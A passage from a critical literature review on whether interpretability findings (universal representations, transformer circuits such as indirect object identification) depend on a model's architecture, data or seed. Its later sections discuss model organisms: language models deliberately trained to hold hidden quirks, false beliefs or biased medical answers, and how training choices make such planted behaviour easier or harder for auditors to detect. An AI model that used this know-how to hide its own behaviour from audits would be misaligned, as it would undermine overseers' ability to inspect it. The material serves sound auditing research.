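However, models drawn at random differ in architecture, objective and size as well as data. If holding the first three constant reduces the variation, at least one of them may well affect universality, contrary to the general conclusion. The right baseline for the effect of data would be seven models trained on one dataset with different seeds. Web collections are also fairly similar, so a more unusual dataset might have had a larger effect.

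The revised version of the paper includes such a dataset. Four self-supervised models differed only in their training images. The one trained on faces had a universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. With one model per dataset, the seed could explain some of the gap, but an almost twofold difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that training data barely matters.

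The revision also reports an intervention in which nine models received further training to make their similarities more like those that people perceive. Universality rose in eight of them. Because this compares each model with itself, architecture and original training data can't explain the change. The experiment shows that training choices can change universality, but it can't separate the effects of the new objective and the new data, because the further training introduced both.

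The comparisons do support the more limited conclusion that universal dimensions are not peculiar to one architecture or objective, since they appear in models of many kinds. A model's training may still substantially affect how universal its dimensions are on average.

### Universal dimensions and random seeds

An earlier study included the seed baseline that Mahner and colleagues lacked. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined three sets of trained networks:

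- 20 with the same architecture, task and data but different seeds
- 19 with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet pictures
- 9 with the same architecture but different tasks, including classification and several self-supervised tasks.

They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are independent directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then tested how well a linear regression could predict each component from the activations of every other network in the set. A component's universality was the median correlation between its predicted and actual values.

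In all three sets, most components appeared in only one network, and a few appeared in nearly all of the networks. Many components therefore fail to reappear even when only the seed changes, as with single neurons in GPT-2 models.

The universal components were also the easiest to predict from brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. The rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.61 in the set with different seeds, 0.65 with different architectures and 0.68 with different tasks. Part of this relationship arises because universal components tend to have the most variance. After controlling for variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

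Twenty untrained networks also shared components, so some agreement between networks comes from the images and the architecture without any learning. Their shared components mostly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness, and resembled brain activity much less than those of trained networks.

Chen and Bonner emphasise that universality depends on which networks one compares. If researchers trained a set of networks to count red pixels, that feature would be universal within the set despite being useless. Likewise, many of the 162 models that Mahner and colleagues studied learned from ImageNet, so a model trained on faces may score low partly because the collection contains few others like it. When Mahner and colleagues left out whole families of models, the ranking of the rest stayed similar but not identical, with a correlation of 0.83.

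### Do similarities between models carry over?

Ciernik and colleagues asked whether two models that represent photographs of flowers similarly also represent medical images similarly.

For each of 23 image datasets, they computed CKA, the similarity measure from the section on seeds, for all 2,016 pairs of models. They then took two datasets at a time and correlated the two lists of similarities. A high correlation means that model pairs that are more alike on one dataset also tend to be more alike on the other. The average correlation was 0.76, so the similarities mostly carried over between datasets.

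The training objective made the clearest difference. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and similarities between image–text and supervised models carried over worst. Architecture seemed to matter little and model size only somewhat more.

Because objective and data are so closely linked in this collection, Ciernik and colleagues also made a smaller comparison with six reference models, one convolutional network and one transformer for each of the three objectives. The pattern was the same for both architectures, which makes architecture an unlikely explanation. But the supervised models still learned from ImageNet and the image–text models from captioned web pictures, so objective and data remain linked for these models. The evidence is better for self-supervised learning. One reference model learned from ImageNet-1k and the other from 142 million images, and similarities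 with other self-supervised models carried over well for both.

Training data appeared to have little effect in the main study, but Ciernik and colleagues had deliberately left out models trained on specialised images. They later compared four architectures, each already released in a version trained on ImageNet-1k and a version trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, so the comparison covered every combination of architecture and dataset. Similarities carried over better among the networks trained on scenes, so the kind of training data can matter. But four networks form only six pairs, so each correlation is calculated from six points.

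### Why the studies seem to disagree

A third answer about similarity to the brain comes from an earlier controlled comparison by Conwell and colleagues (2024, *Nature Communications*), which also supplied most of the models that Mahner and colleagues used. Mahner and colleagues cite it among studies that found that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for a model's similarity to brains and behaviour. Ciernik and colleagues credit it with showing that training data may be the most important factor, although they describe the outcome as similarity between models.

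So training data seems to matter most in one study, the objective in another, and no single factor in a third. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. A new dataset could make every model in a collection more like the brain without changing how often one model's dimensions recur in the others. A new objective could change which models resemble each other on medical images without changing their similarity on everyday photographs.

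Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, show how much the choice of outcome can matter. They used the same 23 Taskonomy networks to predict the responses of single neurons in two areas of the macaque brain: V1, an early stage of visual processing, and V4, a later one. For V1, the least successful group of tasks achieved over 74% of the best group's improvement over an untrained network, while for V4 the least successful group achieved only 16%. A researcher who had recorded only from V1 would have concluded that the training task makes little difference.

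The measured effect of training data also depends on which datasets are compared. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compared ImageNet with three other training datasets, using networks of two architectures. The networks trained on ImageNet predicted neural responses best, even though one of the other datasets had 3.5 billion Instagram images. Mahner and colleagues, by contrast, compared two versions of ImageNet and found almost no difference in universality. Both results could be right, because the studies measured different outcomes and the two versions of ImageNet are far more alike than ImageNet and the Instagram dataset.

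None of these outcomes identifies a mechanism. As The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* points out, a model's activations capture so many aspects of an input that they can predict brain activity for reasons unrelated to how the brain works. Two models can likewise arrange images similarly but compute that arrangement in different ways. Even if architecture has little effect on the similarity of representations, it could still have a large effect on circuits.

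### What matching can rule out

Released models are most useful for refuting claims that something is necessary or sufficient for a finding. If the finding appears in a convolutional network, it doesn't require a transformer. If it appears in one transformer but not in another, being a transformer isn't sufficient to produce it. Both conclusions hold even when the collection of models is unbalanced.

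Estimating the size of an effect is harder. Matching removes only the differences researchers know about and can match on. Two models with the same objective and dataset may still differ in learning rate, training time or how their developers cropped and recoloured the images. Most released models also come from a single training run, so a difference between two matched models could come from the random seed rather than the attribute of interest.

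Developers also choose which models to release. If an architecture learned good representations only from carefully selected data, its developers would discard the failures and publish the successes, and outside researchers would see no sign that it is more sensitive to data than other architectures are. Studying more released models wouldn't solve this, because the failed ones would still be missing.

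Researchers who need the missing combinations have to train models with them. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained self-supervised vision transformers, systematically varying the model, the training and the data, and then compared the networks with brain recordings. Released models can help researchers decide which combinations are worth training.

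### Which language models allow similar comparisons?

Language models offer fewer matched comparisons, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Several open families are useful exceptions.

| Models | Main difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia models of different sizes | Number of parameters | Depth and width, which usually change together |
| Pythia with and without duplicate documents | Repetition of documents in the training text | Number of passes through the text |
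| Pythia and the original Mamba models | Architecture | Training settings such as the learning rate |
| DataDecide, from the research institute Ai2 | 25 training datasets, each used at 14 model sizes | Little else, but the models have at most about a billion parameters |
| Llama models before and after instruction tuning | Additional training | Data and objective together |

The comparison in the third row would improve on the first section's comparison of Mamba with GPT-2 small. Pythia and the original Mamba models learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer, and some of them are similar in size. If the circuit for indirect object identification differed between a Pythia model and a Mamba model of similar size, training data would be a much less likely explanation. The seeds and training settings would still differ, but for Pythia models with up to 410 million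 parameters, researchers can use the ten released seeds to check how much the circuit varies within one architecture.

DataDecide comes closest to a crossed experiment because it trains every model size on every dataset. A researcher could use it to test whether the effect of data on a circuit depends on model size. But it has only one type of architecture, and Pythia and Mamba share one main source of text, so none of these families can show whether the effect of training data depends on architecture.

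## Do circuits recur across models, and are they specific to a task?

A circuit that researchers find in two models may be the mechanism both use for a particular task, or it may be general machinery that both need for every task. Researchers can tell which by arranging their results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each evaluation task. Comparing the entries in a column shows whether the circuit recurs across models, and comparing the entries in a row shows whether it is specific to a task.

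Such a grid is a crossed design, but it does not cross the factors that matter most for attribution. Each row is a released model, which combines an architecture, a training dataset, a tokenizer and a seed. All the models learned mainly by predicting the next token, so comparing columns cannot show the effect of the training task.

### Early evidence for reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium, indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Largely the same heads detected the repeated word and copied the answer. The circuits differed mainly in the step between. In IOI, inhibition heads steered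 the copying heads away from the wrong name, while in Colored Objects a different set of heads steered them towards the right object.

Overlap alone could mean that these heads are useful for everything, so the researchers also tried an intervention. GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and the inhibition heads were active but gave no useful signal. When the researchers forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the rise is not very surprising by itself. Better evidence is that the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

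They also looked at greater-than, the task of completing a span of years with a later year. Only 3 of the 18 components in its circuit were also in the IOI circuit. However, 9 of the 18 were feed-forward blocks, and the IOI analysis had searched only attention heads. Of the 9 attention heads, 3 were in both circuits.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared models instead of tasks. They studied IOI and three other tasks throughout the training of Pythia models of different sizes. For IOI, they removed the types of head expected from the GPT-2 circuit and compared the effect with that of removing everything that could influence the same step. At the last step, the expected heads were name movers and copy suppression heads, which make a name less likely if the model already favours it. Together, these heads accounted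 for over 70% of the effect in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the overall algorithm stayed much the same. The circuits also differed slightly between model sizes, as only the smallest of these models had no duplicate token heads in its circuit.

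All the Pythia models share their architecture and training data, so the study is good evidence that the IOI algorithm persists across model sizes and through further training. For the same reason, Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether this holds in other model families.

### Removing another task's circuit

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. The six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. These five models come from only three separate pretraining runs.

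1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and feed-forward block with EAP-IG, the discovery method described earlier, and kept the top 10%.
2. The task's circuit consisted of the components that they had kept for at least half of the prompts.
3. They measured consistency as the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts.
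4. They set the outputs of a circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. Let D(A, B) be the loss on task A after removing task B's circuit. The specificity gap for task A is then D(A, A) minus the average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks.

They then repeated the procedure with individual neurons from the feed-forward blocks instead of whole components. Median consistency was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons, but the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. On average, removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, compared with a gap of 0.7 points for component circuits. The table shows the average gap for each model, including results from a second discovery method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different attribution signal.

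| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The contrast between components and neurons appeared in every model and with both methods, and it remained when Li and Subramani replaced outputs with their averages instead of zeros. But the size of the circuits probably explains part of it. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 feed-forward blocks, so a 10% circuit contains 24 components. With EAP-IG, nearly all of these were feed-forward blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so the circuits for unrelated tasks had to be almost identical.

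Removing such a circuit leaves the model with hardly any feed-forward blocks. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could no longer do IOI without the feed-forward blocks after its first layer. If removing any of the six circuits breaks the model, the specificity gap must be close to zero. Gemma's neuron circuits were far smaller, averaging about 2,200 neurons, roughly a hundredth of the number in 24 whole blocks. A fairer comparison would remove a similar amount of the network in both cases.

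Size explains the near-zero gap less fully in Llama and Qwen, where attention heads made up about two thirds of the components in a typical circuit. Even in these models, feed-forward blocks made up most of the components shared across tasks, including 14 of the 17 shared by all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B. The circuits were generally not task-specific, but addition was a partial exception. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

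The choice of method also affects how much circuits appear to overlap. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Using different methods on two models could therefore make a circuit seem not to recur when it does.

Removing the IOI neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy on IOI. Li and Subramani saw the same with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma, even though removing the features that mattered for a particular prompt made the correct name much less likely. They conclude that the features shared across prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, a circuit built from the components that recur across prompts would leave out the ones that perform the task.

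Two tasks can also use the same attention head in different ways. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, allow for this by comparing directions inside each component. They compute how the loss on a task would change with the component's weights, and find the few directions that account for most of this change across prompts. If U and V hold these directions for two tasks, with r and s directions respectively, the overlap is

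‖UᵀV‖² / min(r, s)

The overlap score is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, attention in the early layers was mostly shared across all tasks, while later layers held circuits for narrower families of tasks. The researchers specified these families in advance, so the method could not have discovered an unexpected grouping. The result still suggests that a circuit's later layers are a better place to look for task-specific mechanisms.

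### Several circuits for one task

The columns of the grid assume that each task has one circuit per model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this assumption with 32 variants of four tasks, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The variants differed in features such as word order or the number of people mentioned. For 136 pairs of variants, the researchers checked whether the circuit for one variant also reproduced the model's behaviour on the other.

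| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic (Llama only) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The claim that circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs is based on the 43 pairs (32%) that passed in both directions. The success rate is higher if each direction is counted separately, since 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded. Any shortfall larger than the estimated noise also counted as a failure, even if it was small. Entity binding accounted for 101 of the pairs. In this task, the prompt lists what several boxes contain and the model must name the contents of one of them.

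Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first box in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the last box (a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model). Sequence completion passed in both directions for every pair in all three models, whereas every model had at least one IOI pair that failed in both directions. How far a task splits into different mechanisms may therefore depend more on the task than on the model, although three models and a few pairs for each task and model are not much evidence.

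A single circuit can combine several mechanisms, which matters when comparing models. When the researchers mixed arithmetic and entity binding prompts, they found a circuit that worked about as well on each task as a circuit found for that task alone. Most of its connections also appeared in one or both of the single-task circuits. Two models with the same mechanisms could therefore have different IOI circuits if they use those mechanisms on different IOI prompts.

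The separate circuits in this experiment were quite specific. In Llama, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. Li and Subramani used the same discovery method and found almost no specificity in component circuits, but they tested it differently, by removing a circuit. This harms a second task if the circuit contains anything that task needs. The data-driven study kept only the circuit's connections and disrupted the rest, which harms a second task if the circuit lacks anything that task needs. If two tasks share most of their components but each also needs a few of its own, their circuits would look unspecific when removed and specific when only their connections are kept.

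### Three models with different leading heads

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared the language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on four tasks: IOI, greater-than, successor sequences (such as days of the week) and variable binding (recalling which city a person lives in). OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

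Xu first selected heads by where they attend. For example, the name mover candidates were the five heads whose attention at the end of the prompt most favoured the correct name over the repeated one. Xu then replaced these heads' outputs with their averages and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the changes for IOI in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
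|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Accuracy before removal | 90 | 88 | 59 |

The most important type of head was different in each model, and Xu concludes that the procedure carries over to new models but the specific circuit does not. The large differences are hard to dismiss, especially for the previous-token heads, but the models may have more in common than the table shows.

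One reason is that accuracy is a poor measure for OLMoE. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% it gave the highest score to a word that was not a name. Removing the S-inhibition candidates barely changed its accuracy but cut the average gap between the two names' scores from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore seem to matter in all three models.

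The result for Pythia's name movers also conflicts with the work of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy suppression heads were the main contributors to IOI in Pythia models. Xu selected heads by their attention alone. Wang and colleagues found that the negative name movers in GPT-2 small also attend to the correct name, so Xu's candidates in Pythia may include both heads that help performance and heads that hurt it. Other heads may also have compensated for the ones removed. When Xu removed the name mover and S-inhibition candidates together, accuracy fell by 53 points, much more than when either group was removed alone, and Pythia began to score the wrong name above the correct one.

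As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The control supports some of the effects better than others. In OLMo, removing the name mover candidates lowered accuracy by 17 points, but removing random heads lowered it by 9.6 points on average (standard deviation 8.8), so the evidence that OLMo depends on these particular heads is weak. For OLMoE's name mover candidates, removing the random sets lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average (standard deviation 5.1). Xu reports this as a 34-fold difference, but the ratio is so large mainly because the average drop from removing random heads is close to zero.

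Removing previous-token heads also had very different effects on different tasks:

| Change in accuracy | IOI | Greater-than | Variable binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −82 | 0 | −6 |
| OLMo 1B | +6 | 0 | −32 |
| OLMoE | +26 | −6 | −38 |

In Pythia, previous-token heads are crucial for IOI and irrelevant to greater-than, so removing them doesn't simply break the model. In an analysis of variance of these nine numbers, using the method from the section on crossed designs, the interaction between model and task accounts for about 78% of the variation, the model for 12% and the task for 10%. A researcher therefore couldn't predict how important these heads are from the model or the task alone. However, these numbers cover only one training run per model, so some of the apparent interaction could come from the seeds.

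Xu states that no two of the twelve model-task combinations share the same leading head type with an effect of similar size. The table contradicts this for variable binding, where previous-token heads lead in both OLMo (−32) and OLMoE (−38), the two models with the most similar designs.

### What could explain the differences?

Pythia and OLMo differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer. Xu used only words that were single tokens in all three models, so how the tokenizers split the prompts is unlikely to explain the result. But the tokenizers could still have affected what the models learned during training, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effects of architecture or data.

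OLMo and OLMoE are a closer match. Both follow the design of the Llama models, and Xu lists similar training data for them. They differ mainly in OLMoE's mixture-of-experts layers. Previous-token heads had the largest effect on three of the four tasks in OLMoE, so Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build their circuits on these heads, but this is still a guess based on one model. On greater-than, removing the previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's score by 6.0 points, and removing the heads selected for that task lowered it by 4.6. That difference is too small to establish which group has the larger effect.

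Xu did not retrain any of the models and acknowledges that the leading type of head might change with the seed. In an earlier experiment with six seeds of a much smaller model, Xu found that different individual heads became induction heads depending on the seed. That experiment does not show whether the type of head a model relies on for IOI is more stable across seeds.

### Does GPT-2 small fail at IOI?

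Xu reports that GPT-2 small cannot solve IOI, and gives this as a reason for using models with about a billion parameters. In Xu's test, GPT-2 small gave the correct name as its top answer on 13% of prompts. It ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 57%, not much better than guessing between the two.

This conflicts with the original study, in which Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% and an average probability of 49% for the correct name. The data-driven study separately measured an accuracy of 98.8% when the indirect object came first and 99.6% when the subject did. GPT-2 small was less accurate on harder versions, such as prompts with three people (60.8%), but Xu's prompts had only two people and the usual wording.

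The most likely explanation is a problem with Xu's test of GPT-2. Xu describes checking that every word was a single token for the other three models, but not for GPT-2. A mistake in the spacing before the name could also have made the model look much worse. Whatever the cause, the claim that GPT-2 small can't do the task is wrong. Tigges and colleagues report that Pythia-160M also learns IOI, so smaller models could have been part of the grid.

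### Which parts of a circuit recur?

In the strictest sense, a circuit recurs if the same individual heads carry it out. A circuit can fail this test even within one training run, as in Pythia-160M, where heads took over one another's roles. In the loosest sense, a circuit recurs if another model can do the task, but that model might use a different mechanism.

Types of head are more stable across models than individual heads. S-inhibition heads contributed to IOI in both GPT-2 models, in Pythia, in OLMo and, judging by the margin between the names, in OLMoE, so there is good reason to look for them in a new transformer that solves IOI. But the importance of a type can change between models, and sometimes so can the direction of its effect. For example, negative name movers work against the correct answer in GPT-2 small, but their counterparts in GPT-2 medium and Pythia help.

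There is less evidence that the whole sequence of steps recurs. The sequence recurs fairly well between the two GPT-2 models and among Pythia models of different sizes. But Sun and Toneva, who measured whether two models use the same algorithm, found little similarity between these families on IOI. Xu's experiments can't settle whether the sequence recurs, because they tested groups of heads separately and did not trace how one group passes information to the next. As Wilam argues, universality involves several questions, which can have different answers.

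The recurring parts are also not specific to IOI. GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for Colored Objects, and induction heads help with many tasks. The way a model connects these parts may be specific to the task, which would fit the finding that circuits made of connections worked poorly on other tasks.

A useful next step would be to run Xu's procedure on the ten released seeds of Pythia-410M. If the leading type of head changes from seed to seed, the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE may have nothing to do with their architecture or training data. If the same type leads in all ten, researchers could train OLMo's architecture on Pythia's data, with the same tokenizer, to find out whether architecture or data causes the differences.

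## Does an interpretability method's success depend on how the test model was trained?

When studies find different mechanisms in two models, either the models differ or one of the methods has failed. Researchers can't easily tell which, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an ordinary language model. They therefore also test their methods on model organisms, which are language models they have trained to show an odd behaviour, or quirk. An investigator, usually another language model, uses the interpretability method to look for the quirk without being told what it is, and the method's score reflects how often the investigator succeeds. In *Pando* (2026), for example, the models make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, and an AI agent has to work out the rule well enough to predict new decisions.

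People want to use these scores to predict how well a method will work on models whose flaws nobody planted. But a high score could mean the method is good, or that the researchers happened to plant the quirk in a way that is easy to find.

### Traces of narrow training

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished chat model further on data solely about the quirk. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 such models with their originals. They ran each pair on the same unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

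These averages showed what the extra training was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one of the top tokens was "Culinary". An AI agent that saw such results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that narrowly trained models overfit. If every training document has the same topic, a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. When they replaced the part of the activations that represents the topic with the original model's values, three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left few or no such traces. So a method that does well on narrowly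 trained models may be detecting a side effect of how researchers train them.

### Sixty-one models with matched quirks

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used a crossed design to measure how much the training matters. They planted three harmless quirks:

- believing eight false facts about baking cakes
- favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food
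- mentioning submarines when the subject is military.

Each quirk was planted in two base models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, using seven training methods. Six of these fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations of the quirk, documents that describe it, or preference pairs, where training makes the answer with the quirk more likely relative to one without it. Each of these three kinds of data is used alone in one method and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data in another. The seventh method, integrated training, plants the quirk during a normal stage of chat training by altering or adding up to 2.5% of that stage's preference pairs.

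Three quirks, seven methods and two base models give 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in two other orders, and five more use regenerated data for the submarine quirk, for a total of 61.

The team then applied four interpretability methods, mainly to the difference in activations between each organism and a reference model without the quirk.

- Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. An AI investigator reads the descriptions and guesses the quirk.
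- Activation steering adds the average difference to the organism's activations while it writes. An investigator compares the resulting texts with normal ones.
- The logit lens applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, which turns them into token probabilities. The score is the total probability of tokens related to the quirk.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, with a correction for how representations change between layers.

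A quirk may be easier to detect simply because the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on 435 relevant prompts. In the OLMo models, the Italian food quirk appeared 9–15% of the time, the cake quirk 23–31% and the submarine quirk 75–81%. They also checked that the quirks rarely appeared on other prompts and that an investigator couldn't guess them from ordinary outputs. The investigator could guess the quirk in the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the main results leave out those models and their Gemma counterparts.

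### How much did the scores vary?

The table gives the logit lens score for each OLMo model at its best layer, as a percentage of probability.

| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 0.07 | 0.88 | 20.8 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 16.2 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.04 | 0.09 | 68.7 |
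| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 0.12 | – |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4 | 0.04 | – |

The logit lens scored highest with a different training method for each quirk. Training on unmixed documents gave the highest score for the cake quirk and the lowest for the Italian food quirk. Many of the scores are within the noise, so small differences in the first two columns mean little.

An analysis of variance of the first five rows, on a logarithmic scale, attributes about 81% of the variation to the quirk, 4% to the training method and 15% to their interaction. Training method matters within each quirk, but its effect differs so much between quirks that its average effect is small. The interaction share also includes noise, because there is only one model per cell.

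Integrated training had the most consistent results, with the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering with nearly every quirk and both base models. The oracles' accuracy averaged 10.8% on the integrated models, compared with 41.1% on all the trained organisms. The integrated model scored highest on Italian food with the logit lens, but that score comes from layer 7, where Szablewski and colleagues report that no Italian food score rose above the noise.

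Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking of training methods. The rankings for Italian food were similar in OLMo and Gemma, but the rankings for cakes differed substantially. Distillation, in which a new model learns from an organism's outputs, generally made quirks harder to find.

The effect of training also depended on whether the method had a reference model. For Italian food, the oracles' accuracy varied greatly between training methods when they were given activation differences, but was about the same when they were given only the organism's activations. For submarines, the logit lens score fell from 68.7% to below 0.1% without the reference. Auditors of a real model often have no suitable reference, so scores obtained with one may be a poor guide to how well these methods would work for them.

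Data order had little effect on scores for the cake quirk, the only quirk for which Szablewski and colleagues tested it. The three runs of a cake model usually had similar scores, and the exceptions varied much less between runs than scores did between training methods. This is limited evidence about other quirks, because the cake quirk was generally hard to detect and scores close to zero have little room to vary. The submarine scores, which ranged from 3.4% to 68.7%, could be much more sensitive to data order, but nobody has repeated those runs.

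### What changed along with each factor?

In the main set of models, the quirk is confounded with how the researchers made the integrated training data, because they used a different method for each quirk. For cakes, a language model wrote new preference pairs. For Italian food, it rewrote answers in OLMo's own preference data, and for submarines, it rewrote answers from an outside dataset. The quirks also appear at very different rates. The submarine quirk could be easiest to detect because of its content, its data or its strength.

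Szablewski and colleagues also retrained five OLMo submarine models on newly written data for the same quirk, and the new models were generally harder to interpret than the originals. A weaker quirk can't explain this for the two models trained on preference pairs after the normal chat training, because they mentioned submarines slightly more often than their original versions did. However, the learning rate and the number of examples also changed for most of the models. The result shows that two reasonable ways of planting the same quirk can give different scores, but not which property of the data is responsible.

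"Architecture" in this study means the whole base model. OLMo and Gemma differ in their pretraining data and earlier chat training as well as in their design. The integrated method also differs between them. In OLMo, it changes a stage of the original training, while in Gemma, it adds OLMo's preference stage after training had already finished. The comparison is useful for anyone choosing a test model, but it can't show that the network's design itself made a difference.

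Integrated training also combines several changes. It introduces the quirk earlier, uses a lower learning rate than most of the other runs and dilutes the quirk data about 40 to 80 times, while the mixed versions of the other methods dilute it only by half. A useful control would fine-tune a finished model on data in which only 2% of examples concern the quirk. If that model were equally hard to interpret, dilution would be enough to explain the difficulty.

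### What does matching on quirk strength change?

Quirk strength is a result of training, so matching models on it changes what an experiment measures. Without matching, researchers can switch training methods, keep the amount of data the same, and measure how an interpretability method's score changes. If they instead tune each training method to produce an equally frequent quirk, they measure whether scores still differ between training methods.

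Comparing training methods at equal numbers of examples can give a different answer from comparing them at equal quirk rates. Suppose it takes 400 preference pairs or 4,000 demonstrations to produce a certain quirk rate, and that traces in the activations grow with the number of examples, whatever the training method. Models trained on equal numbers of examples would then have equally strong traces. If the models were instead matched on quirk rate, the one trained on demonstrations would have much stronger traces, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that training on demonstrations is inherently easier to detect.

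The differences in the actual experiment were even larger. The integrated OLMo submarine model trained on 385,283 examples, most of them unrelated to submarines, while the unmixed model trained on preference pairs used only 368. Learning rates for the Italian food models varied 20-fold. The factor called "training method" therefore includes the amount of training each method needed.

Matching is still right for an auditor, who examines a model with a certain behaviour and usually doesn't know how it arose. It also supports the study's main conclusion, that differences in quirk frequency can't explain all the variation in scores. To find out how much frequency matters, researchers would have to train each quirk at several strengths, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend.

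Models with matched quirks can also differ in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retested 19 of the OLMo models and found that some had become much worse at ordinary conversation. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). These correlations may partly reflect differences between the three quirks, and they don't show that lost abilities cause the lens to fail.

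The finding matters for an argument for simple model organisms. *Pando* accepts that planted rules are unrealistic, but argues that failures are still informative because a method that performs poorly in a favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This assumes the setting is favourable. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with preference pairs, general abilities improved on average, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities improved most. Some failures on the original models may therefore be due to damage from training.

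This damage has no simple correction. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained models to give biased medical answers. The Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (0.49), but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40).

### Does unrelated data hide a quirk?

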